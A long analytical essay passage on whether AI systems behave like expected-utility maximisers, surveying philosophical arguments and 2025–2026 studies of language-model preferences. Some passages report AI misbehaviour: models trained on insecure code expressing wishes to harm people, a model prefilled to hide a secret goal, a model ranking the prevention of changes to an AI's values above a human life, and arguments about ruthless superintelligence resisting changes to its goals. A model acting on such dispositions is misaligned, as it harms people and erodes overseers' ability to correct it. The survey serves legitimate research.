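If utility functions may range over whole histories, the standard assumes nothing about human beings, but any behaviour counts as maximising. If defenders of the standard restrict the functions, some systems will not count as maximisers, but someone has to choose the restriction. The standard is then human-centred to the extent that human interests determine that choice.

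Roko's restriction to world states seems to come from physics. In classical mechanics, the exact state of a closed system at one moment fixes its entire past, so a utility function over exact states can still reward a particular history by assigning a utility of 1 only to states that could have resulted from it. To exclude such functions, we must describe states less precisely and leave out the traces of how they came about. A physicist who describes a gas by its temperature and pressure does this, but chooses those quantities partly because people can measure and use them.

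Descriptions of states also go out of date. Roko argued that a fixed list of possible states is unsuitable for an agent whose intelligence is increasing, because the agent will outgrow the list. Suppose an eighteenth-century engineer had built a machine to collect caloric, the fluid that people once thought heat was. When the machine learned that caloric doesn't exist, someone would have to decide which modern quantity its goal referred to.

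Restricting utility to states at a single moment would also exclude goals that many agents have. Another commenter, Carl, pointed out that a hedonist doesn't value a single moment of the universe, because pleasure takes time. He added that Omohundro's work uses histories, and Shane said the same of reinforcement learning textbooks. Someone who cares about keeping promises also cares about more than the present state, since whether an act keeps a promise depends on what was said earlier.

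A weaker restriction allows goals that take time but excludes the agent's own actions from the outcomes. Suppose a robot always presses the left of two levers, which delivers oil, while the other delivers scrap. An observer may think the robot wants oil. If an engineer swaps the deliveries and tells the robot, but it still presses the left lever, no strict preference between oil and scrap can explain both choices, though a preference for pressing the left lever can. The test therefore rules anything out only if the observer decides beforehand that pressing a lever is a means and oil is an end. That may be right for a robot that needs oil, but a pianist may care about the playing itself.

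The restriction to scarce resources depends less on human interests, since every agent needs usable energy. But an agent may have no use for the energy it saves. Omohundro's chess robot can turn extra electricity into more computation and better moves. The robot that twitches according to a list gains nothing from a second battery if the first will last to the end of the list. Whether an agent is wasting energy therefore depends on its goal, which the observer is still trying to discover.

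Computation lets us restrict utility functions by simplicity. Over 20 steps, the two-state universe has 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible histories. If we write utility functions as strings of ones and zeros and allow only strings shorter than 11 bits, we have 2,047 strings. At most 2,047 histories, about 0.2% of the total, can then be the single best according to an allowed function. If we require the observed history to be one of them, most behaviour fails the test.

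This gives the standard real content without mentioning people. But the choice of language determines which 0.2% pass, which is the same problem as choosing a reference machine for universal intelligence. In most ordinary languages, "alternate between A and B" is short enough to pass, so Shane's function would remain acceptable, though it adds little information beyond Roko's three-line program.

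### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked when it is useful to describe something as having goals. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) explains two of his ways of predicting a system. An observer can use the laws that govern the system's parts (the physical stance), or ignore the parts and treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). The intentional stance is justified if it improves the observer's predictions.

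The as-if reading by itself allows Shane's kind of function. Adding Dennett's condition excludes it in most cases, because nobody can write down such a function without already knowing everything the agent would do. By contrast, someone who knows nothing about Stockfish except that it plays to win can predict that it will usually capture an undefended queen.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* applies the same idea to a rock. We could describe the rock as wanting to roll down a hill or as wanting to convince every observer that it is a rock, but neither description helps anyone who already knows about gravity and friction.

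Sometimes a goal predicts a system's behaviour only under familiar conditions. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* discusses a robot programmed to fire a laser at whatever its camera registers as blue. Someone watching it in an ordinary room might conclude that it wants to reduce the amount of blue in the world. But it also fires uselessly at a blue hologram, and at yellow objects if someone fits a lens that makes them look blue. An observer could keep revising the supposed goal to cover these cases. The essay compares this to overfitting a curve by adding complications until it passes through every known point, and concludes that the robot is "not maximizing or minimizing anything".

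A description's usefulness depends on who is using it. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict Wall Street by calculating the motion of every particle, without needing to think of stockbrokers as having beliefs and desires. He thought they would still miss an objective pattern, the one that lets an ordinary observer predict that a broker will place a particular order, whether by telephone or by letter.

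If that is right, the intentional stance is useful because observers have limited computation, and humans are only one kind of observer with that limit. A wolf chasing a deer also does better to anticipate where the deer is trying to go than to calculate the forces in the deer's legs. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the stance is human-centred, but it is incomplete because people find some goals easier to think of than others.

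In the 2008 comments, one reader wrote that expected-utility maximisation is about as powerful as folk psychology, our everyday way of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, and that both fail when we need to understand an agent's inner workings. Another replied that this was like complaining that microeconomics fails at the level of cells. The comparison with microeconomics works if we only want to predict what an agent will do in conditions like those already seen. It may fail in other conditions, as with the blue-firing robot, where only someone who knew how its camera worked could have predicted the effect of the lens.

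### Preferences or mistakes?

Real agents also make mistakes, so defenders usually claim only that capable systems approximate maximisers. To test that claim, an observer has to distinguish a system's goals from its mistakes in pursuing them. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, 2018) proves that an observer cannot do this using only the system's behaviour and a preference for simple explanations.

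They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function *R*, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions, possibly badly. The explanation fits if *p*(*R*) = π, the agent's policy. For example, a man who pays for a gym membership and never goes may want to be fit but lack willpower, or he may be perfectly rational and want exactly the life he has, including the unused membership.

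Whatever an agent does, at least three artificial explanations fit it perfectly:

- The agent is perfectly rational and wants to follow π.
- The agent is perfectly irrational, always doing the worst thing by its own standards, and wants to avoid following π.
- The agent wants nothing and follows π out of blind habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that these explanations, though contrived, are close to the simplest possible. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the man's behaviour is a million bits long. Any correct explanation lets us work out his behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a million bits. Each contrived explanation needs only that program and a few extra lines, so it is almost as short as possible. The explanation we would consider true may well be longer, because it must also specify which of his actions were mistakes, and his behaviour alone doesn't settle that.

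The result also applies to successful machines. We can describe Stockfish as wanting to win and searching for good moves, or as wanting to make whatever moves its program would choose. Both descriptions predict the same moves, and the second is hardly more complex than the first because it consists of the whole program plus one instruction. But a losing move is a mistake under the first description and what Stockfish wanted under the second.

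Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs further assumptions about what counts as rational, which they call normative assumptions. People use many such assumptions to understand one another. If the man says he regrets not going to the gym, we take this as evidence that staying at home was a mistake. We can do this because we share much of his psychology and know what regret usually means.

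With Stockfish we can rely on its purpose instead, since engineers built it to win. An alien historian could also discover this fact about human intentions. For a system with neither a human psychology nor a known purpose, we have no obvious source of normative assumptions. Without them, we can't distinguish a system that roughly maximises one utility function from one that exactly maximises another. This is a serious problem for the prediction that future AI will approximate a maximiser, unless the prediction specifies which utility functions count.

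### Measuring goal-directedness

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau et al., 2018) tries to turn Dennett's idea into a measurement. A system can be described as a device, by how its inputs lead to outputs, or as an agent, by what it is trying to achieve. The paper uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the system is to be an agent, given how it moves.

In a simplified version, something moving through a maze comes to six forks and turns towards food each time. A device that turned at random would have a 1/2 chance of doing this at each fork, and about a 1.6% chance of doing it at all six. An agent that wanted food and chose correctly 90% of the time would have about a 53% chance of doing it at all six. If we thought the two explanations equally likely at the start, we should now be about 97% confident that it is an agent, but only about 26% confident if we had started at 1%.

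The answer therefore depends on the starting probabilities and on which devices and goals are listed. A device with the six correct turns written into its program would also predict the behaviour perfectly, so it would need a low starting probability, presumably because its program is longer. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this dependence by calling their definition of agency relative.

MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use a different comparison. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), they build on Dennett by measuring how well supposed utility functions predict an agent's behaviour. Their baseline is random choice. For a choice between two options, suppose an agent picks the better option by some utility function with a probability *p* of at least one half. Its score, in bits, is then

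$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

On this measure, a rat that goes to the cheese 90% of the time scores about 0.53 for the goal of getting cheese. A rat that always goes there scores 1, and one that goes there half the time scores 0. The measure treats mistakes as noise, so an agent that approximates a maximiser gets a partial score. The first rat can also score 0 for a different goal, such as going left, if the cheese is on the left half the time.

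An observer who doesn't know a system's goal would naturally try many utility functions and report the highest score. But if the list includes functions over whole histories, Shane's construction applies again. The alternating program, the blue-firing robot and the robot following a list of random numbers all score the maximum, because for each of them some function predicts every action. The measure distinguishes these systems from the rat only if someone shortens the list of functions.

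A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent must act without seeing the full state of its surroundings, such as finding an exit in the dark. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* gives a way to check, without comparing predictions, whether a machine's internal states could represent beliefs about the hidden facts, and whether the machine acts optimally given those beliefs and a goal. This is more demanding than fitting a utility function to behaviour, because the internal states must also change as beliefs should. The interpreter must still supply the POMDP, including the goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) is a related attempt to define when someone may attribute goals and beliefs to a system whose behaviour involves chance.

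Later work on language models often avoids having to discover the goal by giving the model one. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) asks how much of its ability a model uses on a task, such as building a tower of blocks of a certain height. The score compares the model's actual result with the result it could have achieved:

$$GD = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

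Suppose random choices earn 2 points, and a model that measures blocks poorly could earn 8 by doing its best. If it earns 5, its goal-directedness is (5 − 2)/(8 − 2) = 0.5. If it earns 8, its score is 1, even though a model that measured better could earn more. The definition therefore separates trying from ability, unlike a capability-based definition of intelligence. But someone has to choose the task and work out which abilities it requires. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the model's abilities.

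A low score is also ambiguous, because a model that earns 5 points may be optimising weakly, or it may be optimising strongly for something else. Taylor raised this problem about universal intelligence.

An agent's goals are also hard to infer when its beliefs are false. If it wrongly thinks the exit is on the left, going left is evidence that it wants to leave, but an observer who knows the building may see only a poor choice. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* therefore evaluates a model's actions against its internal beliefs as well as the facts. It cites a 2025 proof by Bellot and colleagues that differences between an agent's beliefs about the world and the world itself strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals from its behaviour. Looking inside the system can reduce this uncertainty, but the observer must then decide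 which internal patterns count as beliefs.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes from problems of this kind that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It finds that one behavioural measure gives counterintuitive results in some unusual cases and cannot be computed in others. It also argues that researchers who look for goals inside a system have trouble saying where a goal begins and ends. According to the paper, such measurements show only how well a formal model fits the system.

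That conclusion makes goal-directedness relative to a model, which is different from making it relative to human beings. A Martian given the same list of utility functions, the same baseline and the same observations of a rat would calculate the same score as a human scientist. Human interests matter more in choosing which utility functions to list. People test a rat for an interest in cheese because they know what animals eat, but they would have little idea what to test for in an unfamiliar machine. If the machine's only goal were to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a list of goals that people find natural would give it a low score, even if it counted very skilfully.

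## Do today's AI systems look more like maximisers or more like people?

Researchers can directly question language models, the programs behind today's chatbots and AI agents, whereas they have to guess which goals to test for in a rat. Since 2025, several research groups have offered language models thousands of choices to see whether a utility function fits their answers.

The results are evidence about whether expected-utility theory predicts how capable AI behaves, but they can't by themselves refute it as a norm or a definition. They are also relevant to the charge of anthropomorphism. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, so human terms that would be misleading for Deep Blue may describe a language model accurately.

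### Preferences among 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one.

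They then looked for utilities that would reproduce those frequencies. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome *x* varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If *x* and *y* have average utilities of 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose *x* 84% of the time.

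The larger the language model, the better such utilities predicted choices that the researchers had held back. Larger models also had fewer cyclic preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For three outcomes picked at random, the largest models' preferences formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for answers chosen by coin toss.

Preferences without cycles can be ranked, but expected utility also requires a measure of how much better one outcome is than another. Mazeika and colleagues therefore offered the models lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and compared each lottery's utility with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. The gap shrank as models became more capable, including when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with the outcome of an election. This is stronger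 evidence of expected-utility maximisation than the ranking is. The researchers inferred the utilities of outcomes from how often a model chose one over another, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived them from gambles, and the two methods need not agree.

When the models could answer freely, for example by naming one painting to save from a museum fire, the largest chose the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict a model's utilities from its internal activity. This is some evidence that the fitted utilities are more than a convenient description of the model's choices, although information can be present in a network without affecting its behaviour.

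One result makes AI systems look more like people than like ideal maximisers. When asked to choose between $1,000 now and more money later, larger models increasingly discounted the future hyperbolically, as people tend to. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, and so change their mind as the date approaches. Exponential discounting, which avoids such reversals, fitted the larger models less well.

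### The same choice in another setting

Mazeika and colleagues checked that GPT-4o's preferences survived translation into other languages, typing errors, new labels for the options and pages of unrelated computer code. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) instead asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and compared those choices with the ones the models made when asked directly.

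The overall ranking of 50 outcomes changed little between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96, but about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions, but it did so for no region in the news, Reddit or bare-question settings.

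Ratios of utilities are meaningless without a fixed zero, so Trhlik and colleagues assigned zero to "no change". When an outcome's utility is close to zero, a small shift can produce an enormous ratio, which may explain some of the most extreme results, though probably not the typical one. They also leave open whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user wanted. A human ghostwriter would argue differently in a school essay and on Reddit without changing their own views.

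Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for inconsistency within a single setting. A model that would rather see a disease cured in one country than own a yacht should still prefer the cure when it reaches ten countries. They wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each rung better than the last, and had models compare every rung with 30 unrelated statements. A model passed the test for a ladder and an unrelated statement if its tendency to choose the ladder statement never fell from one rung to the next.

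On average, models passed 59.5% of the time. One small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure, so this score makes the models look worse than they are. If the six steps were independent, an 8% chance of a dip at each would produce about the same score. When asked to compare two rungs directly, the models chose the better one 97% of the time.

Larger models were not necessarily more consistent in this test. GPT-5.4 passed 41% of comparisons, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini passed 54%. Letting the models reason in writing before they answered raised these scores to 59% and 74%, but it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 80% to 71%. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80%. However, its choices barely changed from rung to rung, and choices that don't change at all pass the test, so part of its score may reflect indifference to the improvements.

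Researchers also disagree about what the remaining inconsistency is. Mazeika and colleagues treat it as random noise around one set of utilities. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a model often contains several consistent rankings and draws on different ones at different times. They tested this on seven models with downloadable weights. If the inconsistency were ordinary noise, a model that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed.

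The rule assumes equal noise for every outcome. Mazeika and colleagues allow the noise to differ, so their approach is compatible with some violations of the rule, but not with true cycles. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B tended to choose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Averaging over several rankings can produce such a cycle, just as majority voting did among the three merged programs.

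Chawla and colleagues call this picture a "parliament of thoughts" and trace it to the millions of people whose writing the models learned from. But they also found several rankings in some models' answers about which of two cities has more people, and differences in values can't explain those. The number of rankings varies between models. One was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's answers to the car dilemmas, but describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's took the equivalent of nearly five.

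*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) adds to the evidence that more capable models are more consistent. It describes experiments in which 20 models had to perform the tasks they chose, and the more capable ones had stronger and more coherent preferences. This is compatible with Trhlik and colleagues' finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more sensitive to its setting than the much smaller Llama 8B. A more capable model may be both more consistent within one setting and better at noticing that the setting has changed.

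### Preferences and effort

A maximiser's preferences guide everything it does, so it should work harder for outcomes it values more. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations. They told the model that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if its entry won a competition, and they varied whether the model ranked that outcome high or low.

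Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better work, since the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged the models to make an effort. The models did respond to some consequences, writing worse entries when winning would support a harmful cause.

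In three of the four sets of outcomes, even the low-ranked ones involved saving lives, so a model might have had good reason to try hard whichever outcome was offered. But models did no better when offered a favourite outcome than when offered nothing. Another possible explanation is that the models doubted the sponsor existed. Even so, this is the most direct evidence against treating the fitted utilities as goals. The models behaved more like survey respondents who give consistent opinions but don't act on them.

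### Choices between gambles

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compares the choices of 20 AI models and 360 people with those of *economicus*, an imaginary agent that always chooses the gamble with the higher average payoff. The models and people all faced versions of the same three pairs of gambles.

The models fell into two groups. Models trained to reason through problems, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose much as *economicus* did, with correlations from 0.86 to 1. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, had correlations below 0.5, and their choices changed easily with the order of the options and with whether the question mentioned gains or losses. Neither group resembled people. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 with human choices.

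*Economicus* is a narrower standard than expected utility, which allows for caution about money. The human participants' correlation of 0.14 with *economicus* therefore does not prove that they were inconsistent, and the researchers had chosen gambles on which people tend to depart from *economicus*. Comparisons between related models suggested that training in mathematics explained the reasoning models' success, so these models may treat a gamble as an exercise with a correct answer. When the researchers replaced the stated odds with a list of past payoffs, which makes the calculation less obvious, all the leading models moved away from *economicus* and towards people.

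*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that models satisfied them more often when allowed to reason first. In detailed tests, one small model, Qwen3-4B, took stated probabilities at face value and followed average payoffs closely, but it strongly preferred a bet with known odds of 50% to one with unknown odds. A maximiser could have this preference if it expected the unknown odds to be below 50%, but not if it would still avoid them when the winning and losing outcomes were swapped.

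They also found that a prompt asking Qwen3 to simulate even mild fear stopped it from gambling at all. Fear makes people more cautious too, though seldom to that extent. If a short instruction can switch the model from calculated gambling to refusing every gamble, the calculation looks more like a default style than a fixed feature of the system.

People usually dislike losing money more than they like winning the same amount. In prospect theory, the leading psychological account of risky choice, someone who faces an even chance of losing *L* needs a possible gain of about λ*L* to accept the bet. A standard estimate for people is λ = 2.25, so they would need a possible gain of $225 to risk losing $100. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimates λ for nine models at between 0.88 and 1.59. Yet when the models rated gains and losses one at a time, they did rate losses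 as worse than equal gains were good. They had apparently learned how people talk about losses, but not to choose as people do.

Capable models can still accept trades and bets that lose them money. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that researchers have built money pumps and Dutch books that work on language models. It also suggests that developers could train models not to violate the axioms without deciding what the models should value. If they did, models would resemble maximisers because engineers had used the theory as a training target, and Omohundro's prediction that machines of any design will correct their own violations would remain untested.

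### Systematic errors and random ones

If capable AI pursues fixed goals, its failures should be consistent, because it will keep aiming at the same wrong thing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for this pattern by giving models the same task many times. They divided the error into a part that repeats and a part that varies:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

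A model's error is all bias if it always gives the same wrong answer, and mostly variance if its wrong answers differ widely. The researchers call variance's share of the total error the model's incoherence. They measured it on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, using Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Newer models have since surpassed all of these.

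Models' errors were less consistent on tasks that led them to reason longer or take more actions. Even on the same question, a model's errors were less consistent when it happened to reason for longer than usual, though its accuracy was about the same. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy.

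Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. Suppose a weak model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20, and a stronger one has 0.02 and 0.08. Incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, although the stronger model's variance is less than half as large. A system that has a goal can also give varying answers. For example, a student who wants full marks but can't decide between two answers may choose differently on different days.

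Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to fail more through accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Part of their argument is that systems which optimise one fixed objective make up a vanishing fraction of all possible systems. But training can produce very rare kinds of system, such as those that multiply correctly. They also acknowledge that averaging several attempts reduces variance, although an agent acting in the world often can't undo its actions and try again. And if developers train a system on a badly chosen objective, consistent errors could dominate as it improves. The study therefore weakens the claim that capability alone brings coherence, but it doesn't show that very capable systems will lack stable goals.

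### Characters learned from human text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a chatbot is best understood as a character. On their account, a language model first learns to predict text, which requires it to model the real and fictional people in that text. Developers then train it to reply as one character, a helpful assistant. This training refines the character but doesn't replace the human-like material the model built it from.

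Marks and colleagues draw part of their evidence from the unexpected ways that training on one task changes a model's other behaviour. Models trained to write insecure computer code began to express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the training requests openly asked for insecure code, even though the models learned to write the same code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, while someone who writes insecure code on request is just following instructions. The difference would be hard to explain from the rewarded outputs alone.

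Models also sometimes write about themselves as if they were human. Claude has referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and a Claude model that ran a vending machine told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Researchers have found that the patterns of network activity that represent sycophancy or sarcasm in human characters also produce those traits in the assistant.

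When a model states a maximiser's goal, it may be repeating what people have written about maximisers. In one experiment, researchers began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the thought by giving the goal as making paperclips, the standard example of a maximiser's goal in writing about AI risk. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that training had given Claude any such goal, but its training data presumably included text about machines that have one.

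If this account is right, human terms are often the best ones for predicting what an assistant will do, though that wouldn't settle whether it feels anything. The account could also explain why preferences shift between a school essay and a Reddit post, since each setting may call up a somewhat different character. But an assistant could still maximise expected utility under this account, because a character can have consistent preferences. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is. The network might only simulate the assistant, as a computer runs a program, or it might have its own aims and play the assistant to serve them.

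### Approval, imitation and search

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that neither people nor today's language models behave like ruthless maximisers, but he expects later systems to. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he attributes human restraint largely to what he calls Approval Reward. He says the brain rewards us when people we admire approve of us, or when we merely imagine their approval. Byrnes thinks people saving for a car, for example, are usually already enjoying their pride in the plan, even though they seem to be giving up pleasure now for a benefit later.

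This reward also shapes which desires people want to have. If our friends admire open-mindedness, we are content for our values to change. By contrast, a maximiser that wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep that desire until it succeeds, as in Bostrom's argument. An ordinary reward would not produce the human attitude either. Byrnes argues that a robot rewarded by its owner for following rules would learn to want to be seen following them.

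Byrnes thinks language models show some signs of Approval Reward because they imitate people who have it, and he takes no position on whether those signs will last. He expects agents that learn mainly by trial and error to lack it unless programmers build it in, which nobody yet knows how to do. He doubts that a utility maximiser can have it at all. That is too strong if utilities may range over whole histories, since any behaviour maximises some function of that kind, but it is more plausible for an agent that cares only about future outcomes.

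If Byrnes is right, the ruthless maximiser is not much like an ordinary person, because it lacks the motive he considers central to human social life. This helps answer Pinker, who thinks that people project human ambition onto machines. It is a weaker reply to Chiang, who took the company as his model for the maximiser.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes argues that later systems will be different. An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences must have some way of finding actions that work, and he sees two practical possibilities. It may imitate skilled people, and so probably pick up their restraint, or it may search for whatever actions achieve its goal. He thinks language models owe their abilities almost entirely to imitation, and that imitation can't take them far beyond what people already know.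 He concludes that developers who want superintelligence will have to use search, and that the resulting systems will be ruthless unless someone finds a way to restrain them.

Byrnes illustrates this by imagining millions of AI systems sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To invent language, science and industry without textbooks, as humanity did, the systems would have to decide repeatedly which new ideas to keep. He argues that errors would pile up unless the systems judged ideas by their results, and that centuries of such selection would dilute whatever they had learned from people.

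A commenter on the optimists' side replied that people also judge ideas by their results, yet social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. The commenter suggested that a model that began by imitating people might keep human-like goals as trial and error made it more capable, and added that a perfect imitator of people would imitate their ability to invent. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying mathematics, but not the process of Joe learning a subject that is missing from the training data.

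GPT-6 Astra's later success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 counts against a strong version of that answer, because it is hard to describe as repeating what people had already written. But a small game is far simpler than a civilisation, and success at the games doesn't show where the model's restraint would come from if it learned most of its abilities by trial and error. The optimists' reply depends on human-like motives surviving that training, and experiments on current models can't yet show whether they would.

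In his 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If so, a system that is unlike a person isn't necessarily a ruthless maximiser, and an engineer could aim for reliable obedience without first reproducing human approval.
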